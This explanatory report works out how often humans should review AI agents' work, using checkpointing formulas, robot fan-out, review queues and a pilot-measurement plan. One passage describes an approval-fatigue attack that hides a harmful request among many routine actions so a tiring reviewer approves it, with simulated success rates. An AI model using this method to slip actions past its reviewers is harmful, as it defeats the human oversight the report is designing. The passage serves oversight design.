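Reviewing only at the end wastes work if the agent goes wrong early, while stopping to review every few minutes takes up the supervisor's time. Engineers faced the same trade-off with programs that run for days on large computers. These programs regularly save their state at checkpoints, so a crash destroys only the work done since the last one. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits the standard formula for the time between checkpoints to Young, and a later version that includes recovery time to Daly.

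The same reasoning works for human reviews. Let *T* be the agent's working time between reviews, *c* the cost of one review, *v* the cost of each minute of lost work, and *M* the average time between serious errors. Reviews cost *c*/*T* per minute of agent work. An error occurs once every *M* minutes. As *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) explains for computer failures, each one destroys half an interval of work on average. The total cost per minute is therefore

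*c*/*T* + *vT*/(2*M*)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*cM*/*v*)

Suppose a review takes five minutes, the agent makes a serious error every four hours, and each minute of lost agent work takes up a minute of the supervisor's time. The best interval between reviews is √(2 × 5 × 240), or 49 minutes. Reviews then take about six minutes per hour of agent work, and errors take about another six. If the agent made a serious error only every 16 hours, the best interval would double to 98 minutes and reviews would take three minutes per hour. Making the agent four times as reliable cuts supervision per hour to half, rather than to a quarter, because the supervisor also lets the agent run longer between reviews.

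The formula assumes that the reviewer can find where the error began and keep the work before it. If the reviewer must instead discard everything since the last review, each error wastes a whole interval of work and the best interval is √(*cM*/*v*), or 35 minutes in the example. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives this second version for AI agents and tests it with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 5% per step. It correctly predicted which of the tested intervals had the lowest total cost at each of three costs per check. But the checker was a program that never made a mistake, and few human reviews are nearly that reliable.

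Missed errors shorten the best interval considerably. If each review has a 40% chance of finding an earlier error, an error survives for an average of one and a half intervals after the first review. In the original example, this reduces the best interval from 49 minutes to 24. The calculation assumes that the chance of catching an error stays the same at every review, but a reviewer who has already accepted a wrong assumption is likely to accept it again. The formula also excludes the harm caused by errors that survive the final review.

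The formula also assumes that a review takes the same time however much work it covers. If a supervisor needs five minutes to get started plus one minute to read every ten minutes of agent work, the best interval stays the same, but reading adds six minutes per hour of agent work, however reliable the agent is.

The formula also requires the average time between errors to be much longer than the interval between checks. If errors came at a steady rate, an agent that finished only a fifth of its 40-minute runs would make a serious error about every 25 minutes. The formula would give a check every 16 minutes, but that is only a rough guide when errors are so frequent. The formula covers only lost work, so each irreversible action, such as a payment, needs its own approval.

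Errors are not spread evenly across a task. *When Should Users Check?* describes a scheduling model that gives each step its own chance of error and places checks accordingly. In its 48-person experiment, checks during the task cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds. Completion time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to consider.

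The tasks had only 8 to 16 steps, and most of the measured time was spent waiting for the agent, so the saving in attention may differ from these figures. Wang and colleagues also traced early errors in failed runs. Together, these findings support checking the agent's plan and first results early, then checking less often.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out". *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines a robot's attention demand as the fraction of time the user spends interacting with it. Fan-out is one divided by that fraction. A robot that needs attention a quarter of the time has a fan-out of four.

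Measured fan-out is often low. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood, in which people directing simulated robots gained little from having more than about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected that limit to depend heavily on the task.

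In the 96-minute example, suppose the agent works for 40 minutes and the person spends 30 minutes on instruction and review. The person attends to the agent for 30 of every 70 minutes, so the fan-out is 2.3. With repairs included, the person spends 68 minutes per task and the fan-out drops to 1.6, so two agents are enough to keep one person fully occupied.

Adding agents would not increase the amount of work finished. At 68 minutes per task, a person can complete about seven tasks in an eight-hour day with either two agents or twenty, compared with five by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software teams, whose capacity to review does not grow when their agents produce more code. Chen and Stratton's data on companies that adopted coding agents fit this pattern.

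Queues form even when reviewers have spare time, because runs end at irregular times and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

| Reviewer's time occupied | Average wait before a 20-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
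| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |

A small increase in output can therefore cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. If reviewers are occupied 90% of the time, 5.6% more runs will raise that to 95% and more than double the wait. An employer who wants results the same morning has to leave reviewers some spare time, so each can supervise fewer agents than the fan-out.

Reviewers can also clear a queue by reading less carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a count of completed reviews does not show how thorough the reviews were or whether they changed any decision.

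An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones. Turan tested this in the simulation of approval fatigue, with a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 requests. When the system sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attack needed about 100 routine actions to succeed. Sending the reviewer fewer routine actions would also shorten the queue.

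### What to measure in a local pilot

These calculations can start from published figures, but repair time, review time and harm depend on the employer's own work. The employer can measure them in a pilot by randomly assigning real tasks to be done with or without the agent.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time by hand | Time the tasks done without the agent, including any normal review |
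| Instruction | Time from opening the task to starting the agent, plus later rewrites |
| Watching | Minutes spent on approvals, questions and interruptions, excluding other work done while the agent runs |
| Review | Minutes of actual reading and checking for each output |
| Failure rate | Share of outputs that needed repair, with abandoned runs counted as failures |
| Repair | Minutes for each failed output, including those redone by hand |
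| Missed errors | A second person's check of finished work from both groups, without knowing which group it came from |
| Harm | Time and money spent on past errors of the same kind |
| Queue | Time that questions and finished outputs wait for a person |
| Running cost | Model and software charges per task, including failed runs |

Recorded times are more reliable than estimates from memory. Lijo notes that the developers in METR's first productivity trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. The pilot should also compare total hours, because a few long tasks can outweigh many short ones. Lijo's reanalysis of that trial found that AI made the typical task 19% slower and increased total hours by 24%.

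A small pilot can detect only large differences in time. Lijo estimates that it would take about 1,350 tasks to detect a 10% difference reliably if tasks varied as much as in METR's trial. Measuring failure rates takes fewer tasks. If an agent succeeds on about 20% of 50 tasks, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out an 80% success rate.

Rare errors are harder to measure. If a second check of 50 finished tasks finds no missed errors, the true rate could still be almost 6%. If each missed error wastes ten hours, that rate would mean an average loss of 35 minutes per task, more than the 28 minutes saved in the example. It would take 63 checked tasks with no missed errors to be 95% confident that the average loss is smaller than the saving.

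An employer who wants to stop reviewing altogether needs a similar test of the agent's unreviewed output. In Lijo's main example, skipping review makes sense only if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, and passing the test takes 352 drafts in a row without a defect.

If the pilot also sets a policy, such as a confidence level above which outputs skip review, the employer should choose it on some tasks and test it on others. Chatrath and colleagues found that, across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed this test with the five-point safety margin, but only 46% passed without it. They also require a new test after any important change to the model, its tools or the mix of tasks. An employer whose software updates to a new model automatically may therefore need to repeat the pilot every few months.
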